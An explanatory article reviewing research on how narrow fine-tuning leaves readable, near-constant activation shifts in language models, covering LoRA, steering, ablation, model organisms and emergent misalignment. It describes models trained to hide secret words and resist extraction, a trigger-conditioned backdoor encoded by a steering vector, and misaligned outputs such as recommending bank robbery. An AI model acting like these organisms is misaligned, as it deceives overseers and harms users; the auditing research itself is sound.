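# Why narrow fine-tuning leaves localised, one-sided changes inside language models, and how to find them

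## What narrow fine-tuning is and what can be compared inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in stages. They first pretrain the model on a huge and varied body of text, then usually train it on conversations to turn it into a chat assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It is narrow when the data share one theme, format or behaviour, as with medical advice that is always bad, or articles that all repeat the same invented fact about baking.

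Companies fine-tune narrowly to make a model better at a particular job. Safety researchers also do it to produce model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual property to test whether a detection method finds it. Narrow training tends to shift a model's internal state along one or a few directions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this shift often appears even on text unrelated to the training. Model diffing, the study of what changed between two related models, can use this shift. Here it compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, meaning the model just before narrow fine-tuning. The base model may already be a chat assistant, so the version with only pretraining is called the pretrained model.

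### Changing the weights

The plainest way to fine-tune is to let training adjust every weight. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, that means storing another 175 billion numbers for each new task. This expense led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to propose low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains a correction to it. A layer that used to compute Wx from its input x now computes

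Wx + BAx.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the new model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, the products BA make up the whole difference between the two models' weights.

The full matrix has d × k adjustable numbers, while B and A together have r(d + k). A square matrix of width 4,096, the example size in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), has 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-1 correction to it has 8,192, or one for every 2,048 in the original.

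At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the correction is (a·x)b. Because b is the same for every input, the correction can move this layer's output only along b. The input determines how far the output moves and whether it moves forwards or backwards.

A LoRA update is low-rank in each matrix it corrects, but this does not guarantee a simple change in the model as a whole, because LoRA usually corrects many matrices at once and later layers transform what earlier ones produce. Full fine-tuning may still produce a simple change. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. This fits their hypothesis that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change.

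### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the vector after a given layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling steps. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, and later layers can react to it.

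This gives model diffing its basic quantity. Run the same text through both models, stop at the same layer and the same token, and subtract:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base).

Here h is the residual-stream vector and δ is the activation difference. The subtraction makes sense because one model started from the other's weights, so each coordinate probably plays much the same role in both. It would be nearly meaningless for two models trained separately.

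The state h is a vector of several thousand numbers that are rarely informative one by one, so researchers work with directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v, and the dot product h·v measures how much of v the state contains. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions, so adding more of v makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There is good evidence for it with some concepts and clear counterexamples with others.

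The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why single coordinates are so hard to interpret. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and a model may use these to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, measuring one concept also picks up a little of many others, an effect called interference. If the hypothesis is right, an activation difference is likely to be a blend of concepts, and a direction labelled "risky finance" may well carry other things too. The model may also represent risky finance in other places.

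### Intervening on a direction, and reading it

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's state while it runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Steering is positive when α is above zero and negative when it is below zero. Refusal is the standard example. The refusal vector is the model's average state over prompts that a chat model refuses, minus its average state over prompts that it answers. Adding this vector pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model away from refusing.

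Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Minder and colleagues use a gentler version, which replaces the removed value with the base model's value. This undoes the fine-tuning along one direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Steering tests whether a direction can cause a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model depends on that direction to produce it. Neither test is conclusive. An added vector may affect several features at once and cause the behaviour indirectly. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

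To read a vector from inside a model as words, one can use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally multiplies its final state by an output matrix to give each entry in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to a state from the middle of the network, which produces a ranked list of words called a token readout. It also works on an activation difference, because the difference has the same length as an activation. Barez and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Middle layers may not store information in the format that the output matrix expects, and a word in the list shows at most that one could recover it from the state, not that the model uses it.

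### Four families of model organisms

Most of the evidence on narrow fine-tuning comes from four kinds of model. Minder and colleagues studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion weights: 20 trained on false facts, 6 with emergent misalignment, 1 from subliminal learning and 6 taboo models.

To implant a false fact, researchers generate many synthetic documents that take the claim for granted and train a model on them. One commonly used claim is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others concern a vote on abortion in Kansas and a drug approval.

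A model trained on harmful material from one narrow field, such as reckless financial advice or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to questions from quite different fields. This surprising side effect is called emergent misalignment.

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference, for cats for example, writes lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists acquires the same preference, even though the lists never mention cats.

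The taboo models are named after the board game in which a player must describe a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 of them, each with a different secret word, a common English noun that fits in a single token. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write conversations of three to five turns in which the assistant gives hints and the user either guesses wrong or asks for another hint. Neither ever says the secret word, so it appears nowhere in the training data. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google chat model, on these conversations for up to ten passes, using a memory-saving variant of LoRA at rank 8. To give fitting hints in a new conversation, the model must have inferred the secret word from the hints in its training data.

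These models never revealed the secret word when asked directly, but the logit lens did better. Cywiński and colleagues let each model answer ten prompts, averaged the readout at layer 32 over each answer, and removed the words the model had written. The secret word ranked first in at least one of the ten tries for 35% of the models, and in the top five for 75%. But another language model, given only the hints, guessed the word for 95%. Because the outputs give away so much, Taboo models are a poor test of whether a method can detect something the outputs conceal, though they fairly test whether it can read a concept from the internal state.

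In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a later batch of models differently, to hide the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". They used 300 game conversations, added examples in which the assistant resists attempts to extract the word, and mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-bearing data. They feared that such a small dataset would otherwise leave artificial biases in the activations and make methods that look inside the model seem unrealistically effective. A detection method may therefore give quite different results on two models that both hide "gold" if they were trained differently.

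### What the auditor has

An auditor here is a person or program that has to find out what a fine-tuned model's extra training was about. The auditor has the weights of the original and fine-tuned models and can run any text through either, but doesn't have the training data or any description of it. The auditor can compare the models' next-token probabilities, their weights, and their activations at any layer and position, and can also use steering and ablation.

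These terms assume more access than some auditors have. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors of unreleased models can generally see only inputs and outputs. A developer checking its own models does have the access, as does anyone who downloads a modified copy of a public model and can also get the original.

### What "localised" and "asymmetric" can mean

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the behavioural changes from narrow fine-tuning as "localized and asymmetric". This short description is good, but each word covers several claims, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

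A change can be localised by involving few directions. This is the sense for which Kassem and colleagues have direct evidence. They trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of directions fitted to both models at once, and found that a single direction explained most of the effect in each of their two false-fact models. Their taboo model had two notable directions, and so did the models with emergent misalignment.

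"Localised" can also mean that the change is strong in a few layers and weak in the rest. The same experiments can't show whether this is so, because Kassem and colleagues took activations from only one intermediate layer of each model.

Third, a change can be localised to a few token positions. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the first five tokens of each text. When they extended the search to 128 positions, the later positions generally carried less information about the training, but still some.

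Finally, a change may appear on only a few inputs. Cywiński and colleagues built one such model alongside their later taboo models. It follows hidden instructions written in Base64, a scheme for writing data as a string of ordinary characters, and behaves differently only when the prompt contains one.

A narrow fine-tune is usually localised in the first of these senses, because it involves few directions, but not in the last, because those directions are active on almost any text. Searching for one rare prompt that triggers the behaviour is therefore the wrong way to find the change.

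In one of its two main senses, "asymmetric" means that a feature exists in only one model. Crosscoders measure this by comparing how much a direction contributes to reconstructing each model's activations. Barez and colleagues advise treating such findings as hypotheses, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old concept, making it look like a new feature.

Or it may mean that adding a direction does more than removing it. Kassem and colleagues saw this with emergent misalignment. Positive steering strongly induced harmful answers in the base model, while negative steering reduced them in the fine-tuned model to a lesser degree. The comparison is not quite even. The two tests ran on different models, and on some questions the fine-tuned model's answer was harmless to begin with, which left nothing to reduce. Their own explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis,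 is that the direction mainly amplifies harmful responses and has no matching role in suppressing them. (They also speak of an asymmetry in the crosscoder's inputs, because they feed it responses that each model wrote. That is a design choice in the method and no property of the fine-tuning.)

In these experiments, a direction could be specific to the fine-tuned model in one sense but not the other. The misalignment direction ranked among those most specific to the fine-tuned model, yet adding it to the base model made that model misbehave. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to it, but only the fine-tuned model's state moves along that direction without intervention. The second direction in the same models governs refusal and also ranked as specific to the fine-tuned model. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply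 with harmful ones.

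## Why training on one theme installs a nearly constant shift

The documents in a narrow dataset share a subject, a tone or a format. A model can lower its loss on them by learning what is particular to each document, or by shifting its predictions slightly towards the shared theme on every input. The constant shift is simpler to learn because it doesn't depend on the input. A shift towards baking should raise the loss on text about tax law, but a dataset made only of baking articles contains no such text, so training doesn't correct the shift.

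In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues propose this argument as a hypothesis and describe the resulting shift as a form of overfitting.

### A worked example

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Suppose that baking words make up 2% of the tokens in ordinary text and 10% of those in the fine-tuning data, and that the base model gives them a total probability of 2% everywhere. Now let fine-tuning do only one thing, which is to add a constant b to the logit of every baking word. (A logit is the score that the model computes for a word before it turns scores into probabilities.)

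Adding b multiplies the odds of a baking word by e^b. The best value for the training data is the one that turns odds of 2 to 98 into odds of 10 to 90:

b = ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.69.

The odds rise by a factor of about 5.4. When the next token is a baking word, as happens 10% of the time, the model now gives it five times the probability and saves ln 5 ≈ 1.609 nats. On the other 90% of tokens the probability of the correct word falls by a factor of 0.90/0.98, which costs 0.085 nats. The average saving on the training data is

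0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 ≈ 0.084 nats per token.

On ordinary text the same offset gains on 2% of tokens and loses on 98%, for an average cost of

0.98 × 0.085 − 0.02 × 1.609 ≈ 0.051 nats per token.

The training loss does not include the shift's effect on ordinary text, and that effect is small at first. The loss on ordinary text is at its minimum at b = 0, so a small shift barely raises it, while the training loss falls at a rate of 0.08 nats per unit of b. By b = 0.5, the loss has fallen by 0.037 nats per token on the training data and risen by only 0.003 on ordinary text. A shift can therefore noticeably reduce the training loss while hardly affecting the model's general performance.

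The same offset changes a word's probability by very different amounts depending on the context. Adding 1.69 to a baking word's logit raises its probability from 50% to 84% where the word was already likely, but only from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,800 where it was unlikely. This is why a model can have a constant shift towards baking words and still answer a question about tax law without mentioning baking.

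In Bayesian terms, the offset changes the model's prior. The log odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are its prior log odds plus a term for the evidence, so a constant added to the log odds acts like a stronger initial expectation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports experiments that fit this interpretation. Models needed fewer examples in the prompt to pick up a concept when they were steered towards it, and more when they were steered away from it.

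The example falsely assumes that the base model gives baking words a total probability of 2% everywhere. After a paragraph about sponge cake, any decent language model already gives them a higher probability, so a constant shift towards them reduces the loss by less. The shift helps most near the start of a document, before the context has revealed the subject. This may partly explain why Minder and colleagues generally found early token positions more informative than later ones.

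### How a constant gets into the network

The logit of a word j is the dot product of the final state h with that word's row W_j in the output matrix. If we ignore a final rescaling step, adding a vector v to h changes that logit by W_j·v, regardless of h. Adding a constant vector to the residual stream can therefore produce the constant offset in the example, provided the vector has a large dot product with the rows for baking words.

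Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, give a reason to expect training to build such a vector. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. For an input x with correct next word y, gradient descent pushes the final state in the direction

W_y − Σ_j P(j|x) W_j,

which is the row for the correct word minus the average row, weighted by the model's own predictions P. Averaged over a narrow dataset, whatever is peculiar to one sample mostly cancels and the pull towards the shared vocabulary remains. Zeng and colleagues split the shift in the model's state into a constant μ and a part ν(x) that depends on the input and averages to zero. As μ grows, the correct words become more probable and the remaining error shrinks, so ν(x) has less to learn from. A related argument covers subliminal learning, where Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026),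 in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the gradients carry a small but consistent component along the teacher's steering vector.

Zeng and colleagues present their derivation as motivation and don't claim to have proved that the constant dominates. The last step goes too far by having the constant drive the probability of the correct answer to 1, which would make ν(x) unnecessary. No constant can do this when the correct answer varies between samples. In the baking example, a constant can lower the loss by at most 0.084 nats.

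There is better support for a more modest claim, that the constant part comes early. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that linear and convolutional networks first move towards the best answer they can give without using the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average of the training targets. The study attributes this to bias terms, which are numbers that a layer adds to its output regardless of its input. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model on biomedical material for 10,000 steps and compared its mean shift during training with the final one. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, was already 0.51 after 250 steps and reached 0.92 by step 5,000. The shift kept growing for much longer, from 0.42 times the size of the activations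 at step 1,000 to 1.09 times at the end.

A LoRA adapter has no bias terms. It adds BAx, which depends on x, so it isn't obvious how it could add a constant. It can do so because the inputs to a layer don't average to zero. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, write the effect of any weight change ΔW as

ΔW x = ΔW x̄ + ΔW (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average input to that matrix. The term ΔW x̄ is the same for every input, and no other constant comes closer to the full update in mean squared error. The term ΔW (x − x̄) averages to zero. The split is exact and applies equally to LoRA and to full fine-tuning, so one can ask of any fine-tuned model how much of the change is constant.

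If the constant part of the shift is large, it should remain when the input carries no useful information. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the images with blank ones or noise. Averaged over models for biomedicine, food and remote sensing, the relative size of the shift was 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with noise.

### Adapters that act like a single vector

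Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) take the closest look at what an adapter adds to a language model in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer questions of a kind that the fine-tuning data never contained. In one task, they train a model on the distances and directions between other cities and "City 12345", a city whose real name is withheld, then ask which city it is. In another, they train it on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then ask what the function does. In a third, they train it always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, then ask about its attitude to risk.

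Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 on Google's Gemma 3 12B. For each task, they took an adapter that changed only one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example. They also recorded 20 vectors for an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before the battle of Trafalgar. That gave 40 vectors, or 780 pairs, per task. The cosine similarity within a pair was almost always close to 1 in absolute value. A rank-1 adapter can only add vectors along one direction, but these adapters could have used 64 and used roughly one, on both the training example and the unrelated passage.

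This shows that the adapter pushes along a single direction, but not that it adds a constant vector. A cosine ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign, so the adapter could still have been adding very different amounts at different tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the direction, gave it a fixed length equal to the adapter's average push, and used it as a steering vector in place of the adapter. On the function f(x) = 3x + 2, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well. A fixed vector therefore reproduces much of what the adapter does, but evidently not all of it.

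They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. These vectors matched or beat the LoRA adapters on every task except one involving a backdoor. Single-layer adapters likewise matched or beat adapters in all layers. One adapter at layer 22 was enough for the task of choosing between risk and safety. On the city and function tasks, adapters in all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, while single-layer adapters produced some. They think this is probably because the single-layer adapters overfitted less to the training set.

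However, the shifts for cities and functions were not quite constant, because the researchers added the vectors only at the tokens of the codename. This meant the vector didn't have to encode the condition "when City 12345 comes up". In the risk task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer. These results show that one fixed vector can encode what a dataset teaches, but the Trafalgar passage is better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning applies such a vector everywhere.

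Wang and colleagues compared their learned vectors with an obvious candidate, the model's state for a function's descriptive name minus its state for the codename. For a function called "abcdef" that divides by four, this is the state for "divide_by_four" minus the state for "abcdef". The cosine similarity was very low. The learned vectors also agreed poorly with each other when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Two models can therefore learn the same thing from the same data using vectors that point in different directions.

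Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the approach to behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe habits it learned in fine-tuning even though it was never trained to describe them. They fine-tuned models to take economic risks, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a particular word. They then measured how often the models' answers about themselves matched the training.

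| | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Make Me Say: "ring" | Make Me Say: "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Replacing the rank-1 adapter with a fixed vector is the informative step here, because it removes only the adapter's ability to vary the amount it adds with the input. The resulting loss was at most 0.09, and there was none when the vector was trained directly. Going from rank 32 to rank 1 led to a larger loss, at least in the word game, where the larger adapters stayed ahead by 0.06 and 0.12.

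Training produced directions specific to each task, not a general direction for self-knowledge that both tasks shared. Cosine similarities between the vectors for risky decisions and those for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and vectors from one task had little effect in the other.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

It is tempting to infer that a constant vector can only produce a constant behaviour. The backdoor task of Wang and colleagues shows otherwise. They trained the model to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe when it didn't. A steering vector that they added to the last token every time, trigger or no trigger, learned this almost perfectly and got nearly 100% of new examples right. (Neither the vector nor the LoRA adapters made the model able to report that it had a backdoor, which was the actual test of out-of-context reasoning.)

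Wang and colleagues suggest that attention explains how a constant shift can produce a backdoor. At each token, attention compares a query with keys at earlier tokens to determine where to read from. A constant change to the query at the last token could make it match the key at the trigger. The model would then pick up information that pushes it towards risk when the trigger is present, but the altered query would have no key to match when it is absent. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer, which they call preliminary evidence for this explanation.

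Something similar happens at the output. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to its last layer. This closed more than half of the gap to a fully trained model. The vector was added at every token, but its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer, where it mainly made "To" more likely. Appending "To" to the prompt gave the unmodified model about three quarters of that gain. Elsewhere in the answer, "To" was presumably too unlikely for the vector to matter, just as baking words are in an answer about tax.

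Sinii and colleagues also followed vectors from earlier layers through the rest of the network. One layer later, the shift each vector caused was still nearly uniform across tokens, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8. After that, the similarity fell, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end. So later layers turn an exactly constant shift into a roughly constant one. This is one reason to expect activation differences to have a large constant part plus some variation, even if the original change was the same for every token.

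### Taking the direction out of false-fact models

If the offset works as it does in the baking example, removing it should raise loss on the training data and lower it on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues tested this on models they had trained on false facts, using the replacement form of ablation.

They started from δ̄, the activation difference at the middle layer, averaged over 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side on the same input and replaced the fine-tuned state at every token with

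h̃ = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The causal effect of the direction is the loss with this replacement minus the loss without it. A positive value means the direction was lowering the loss.

As in the example, the effect on the fine-tuning data was clearly positive for all three models tested, averaged over three false facts. On ordinary pretraining text, the effect was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, also as in the example, so these models predicted ordinary text better once the direction was removed.

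Replacing part of one model's state with another's could do damage in itself, so the test needs a baseline. Minder and colleagues ran the base model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the other. Such a difference probably lies in the part of the space that the model uses. A random vector would be a weaker baseline, because a model's state has so many dimensions that the vector may lie almost entirely in directions the later layers ignore, in which case replacing the state along it changes nothing. The researchers repeated the test with 64 activation differences and found average effects close to zero, so replacement along a typical meaningful direction does little harm.

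Gemma 3 1B was the exception. The effect on ordinary text was slightly positive, but the baseline had risen to about the same level. Minder and colleagues attribute this to a large drift between the two Gemma models, because once their internal representations have moved far enough apart, copying values from one into the other is disruptive along any direction. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the push itself hurts Gemma on ordinary text. On the fine-tuning data, the effect was still far above the baseline.

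The replacement removes everything that fine-tuning did along δ̄, including any part that varies with the input, so the test alone doesn't show that the useful part is constant. The evidence for that is that δ̄ is an average over 10,000 unrelated samples, where a shift that pointed in different directions on different texts would have largely cancelled.

The shift that Minder and colleagues found resembles an adjustment to the training theme that persists when the model reads unrelated text. It is less like overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. A single direction can hardly store thousands of documents, and a push towards baking would presumably help with new baking articles too. Minder and colleagues themselves connect the shift with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what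 a network learned before.

### How much the model depends on the constant

Showing that the loss rises when the constant part is removed is a fairly weak test of its importance. Dang and Ngo ran a stronger test on 31 decision models trained by other people and published by 26 groups. Each model answers a question about a record by choosing one of a few labels, for instance to decide where to send a customer's complaint. Such models are narrow in format but broad in subject. For each one, Dang and Ngo replaced the whole weight update with its constant part, ΔW x̄, using one average for the position where the model answers and another for all other positions, so the added vectors are the same whatever the prompt contains.

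Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of 22 of the models by between 8 and 25 percentage points. In 20 of these, the constant part alone gave a gain of 4.5 to 10.7 points. Models with much larger total gains got hardly more from the constant part.

Dang and Ngo then removed the constant and kept the input-dependent part, and the 22 models retained a median of 94% of their gain. The constant can therefore produce part of the improvement on its own, but it is barely necessary for it. The two parts overlap heavily, since the input-dependent part also corrected a median of 80% of the answers that the constant corrected.

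This is compatible with the false-fact models, where removing one direction did measurable damage, because that damage was measured in loss and this result in accuracy. Loss responds to every small change in probability, whereas accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely one. In the baking example, the whole offset lowers loss by 0.084 nats per token, and removing it might not change any of the top answers.

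Zeng and colleagues addressed the same issue during training by penalising the difference between the two models' average states at layer 21. On biomedical data, this reduced the size of the mean shift at the point they measured from 25.77 to 0.71, and loss on general questions fell from 0.872 to 0.782. In a separate comparison, the penalty left the loss on biomedical material nearly unchanged, at 1.480 against 1.470, although the shift there shrank by only about half. The model could evidently learn the subject with a much smaller constant shift. Some of the shift may have moved to other layers, because the largest remaining shift was at layer 35, where the penalty did not apply.

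All this suggests that adding a constant shift is the easy way to lower the loss, though seldom the only way. Because it is easy, training tends to leave the shift behind, which helps auditors, but a developer who wanted to avoid leaving it could probably do so without giving up much.

### Overfitting, or a concept the model already had?

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" about where the direction comes from. They suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its later computations use these representations. Fine-tuning learns a vector that pushes the state towards one of them. This changes the later computations that use it, including those for questions the training data never covered.

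Some of their own evidence supports this. When they decoded the vector for safe choices with the logit lens, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese verb for "reduce", along with the unrelated word "clarinet". But the vector for Tokyo gave only gibberish.

Better support comes from experiments that add the shift to the base model without fine-tuning it. The base model's weights were never adjusted to use the new vector, so if adding it produces the behaviour, the machinery must already have been in place. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, where the behaviour was "caving", or giving way to a cue in the prompt. The shift came from supervised fine-tuning and was measured on prompts without a cue. The base model caved at a rate of 0.18. Adding the mean shift at layer 12 raised the rate to 0.87, while adding a random vector of about the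 same length left it at 0.18. Putting eight turns of generic dialogue before the prompt also shifts the base model's state, and adding that shift as a vector raised caving to 0.53, so a shift produced by context alone, without fine-tuning, had part of the same effect.

Dang and Ngo found that the constants of different decision models on the same base were largely interchangeable. Adding the average of several groups' constants to the untouched base model raised its accuracy by 8.8 to 10.5 points. Since these constants contain no information about the question, the base model's own weights must be what distinguishes one question from another. The baking example is too simple because it adds its constant at the output. When Dang and Ngo tried this, fitting the best possible offset for each answer label, they gained at most 1.2 points. A constant inside the network does more because the later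 layers compute with it. The agreement between groups may not reflect convergence on a pre-existing concept, though, since 11 of the 31 models came with no information about their training and some may have used the same data.

The overfitting account and the existing-concept account mostly explain different things. Overfitting explains why the shift appears even on text unrelated to the training data, because it lowers the training loss and nothing in training counteracts it. In line with this, Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the shift considerably. The existing-concept account explains why the shift has a meaning that one can read or steer with, and why it changes behaviour far from the training data. In both accounts, training produces an easily learned, general shift that the later layers can already use, and I see no experiment among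 these that would require choosing between them.

The two accounts do differ in what they imply for runs with different random seeds. If training simply found the model's existing vector for a concept, repeated runs should find the same one, but in the function task they didn't. A model may have several directions with much the same downstream effect, in which case talking about "the" direction for a concept is misleading. Neither account predicts which of these directions training will find.

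Neither explains why the push should apply everywhere. A model that can recognise baking text could learn to favour baking only there, leaving its behaviour on other text unchanged, and research on emergent misalignment has directly compared general and narrow solutions of this kind. Minder and colleagues say that the mechanism behind the shift remains unclear. A general push towards baking is also poorly suited to storing a particular falsehood. A model that has learned to set the oven to 450°F must also have learned when that number applies, since making "450" more likely in every sentence would be absurd. A constant shift can supply that information only with help from later layers.

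## Emergent misalignment: why narrow bad advice finds a broad direction

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with other kinds of data. (This is not the Wang group that studied out-of-context reasoning.) They fine-tuned one model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

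A constant shift would explain part of this, since a shift that applies to every input also affects answers to questions about money. It wouldn't explain why training produces a shift that affects topics other than cars, or why the shift makes the model malicious and not just incompetent about engines.

### The model organisms

Models trained on insecure code are awkward to study because their misaligned answers are often incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore replaced the code with three datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, models with as few as 0.5 billion weights became misaligned, and training a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. Models with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers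 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the same three datasets, using rank-32 adapters. They asked each model 168 questions from outside its training domain, eight times each, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. Most answers from these broadly misaligned models were therefore not counted as misaligned.

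Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't cause misalignment just by wearing away safety training. Fine-tuning the ordinary GPT-4o on correct advice about the same subjects didn't misalign it, so the content of the answers matters.

Models can also become misaligned without bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. These models became misaligned too, even though a score contains very little information about malice. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

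Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on another model's judgement, so they need some caution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of only 0.60 with their automatic judge. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the usual evaluation also finds emergent misalignment in Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. The rate in the same model after a harmless fine-tune is therefore a better baseline than zero.

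### Extracting a misalignment direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether separately trained models represent misalignment the same way. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracted one average from the other.

Haseeb and Tahir use a version of this method with paired answers. They start with 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and run the fine-tuned model on all of them. For question i, they average the residual stream at a given layer over the tokens of the misaligned answer, which gives a vector mᵢ, and over the tokens of the aligned answer, which gives aᵢ. The misalignment direction is the average difference, rescaled to length 1:

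v = (1/50) Σᵢ (mᵢ − aᵢ), v̂ = v/‖v‖.

The vector v compares two kinds of text within one model, whereas the activation difference δ compares two models on the same text. v may have existed before fine-tuning, because a base model that can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones probably has a similar vector. v also includes any other differences between the two sets of answers, such as tone or subject.

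According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues made the aligned model misaligned by adding the vector to it. Ablating the same vector, which came from a single misaligned model, made many different misaligned models more aligned. Li and colleagues report that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

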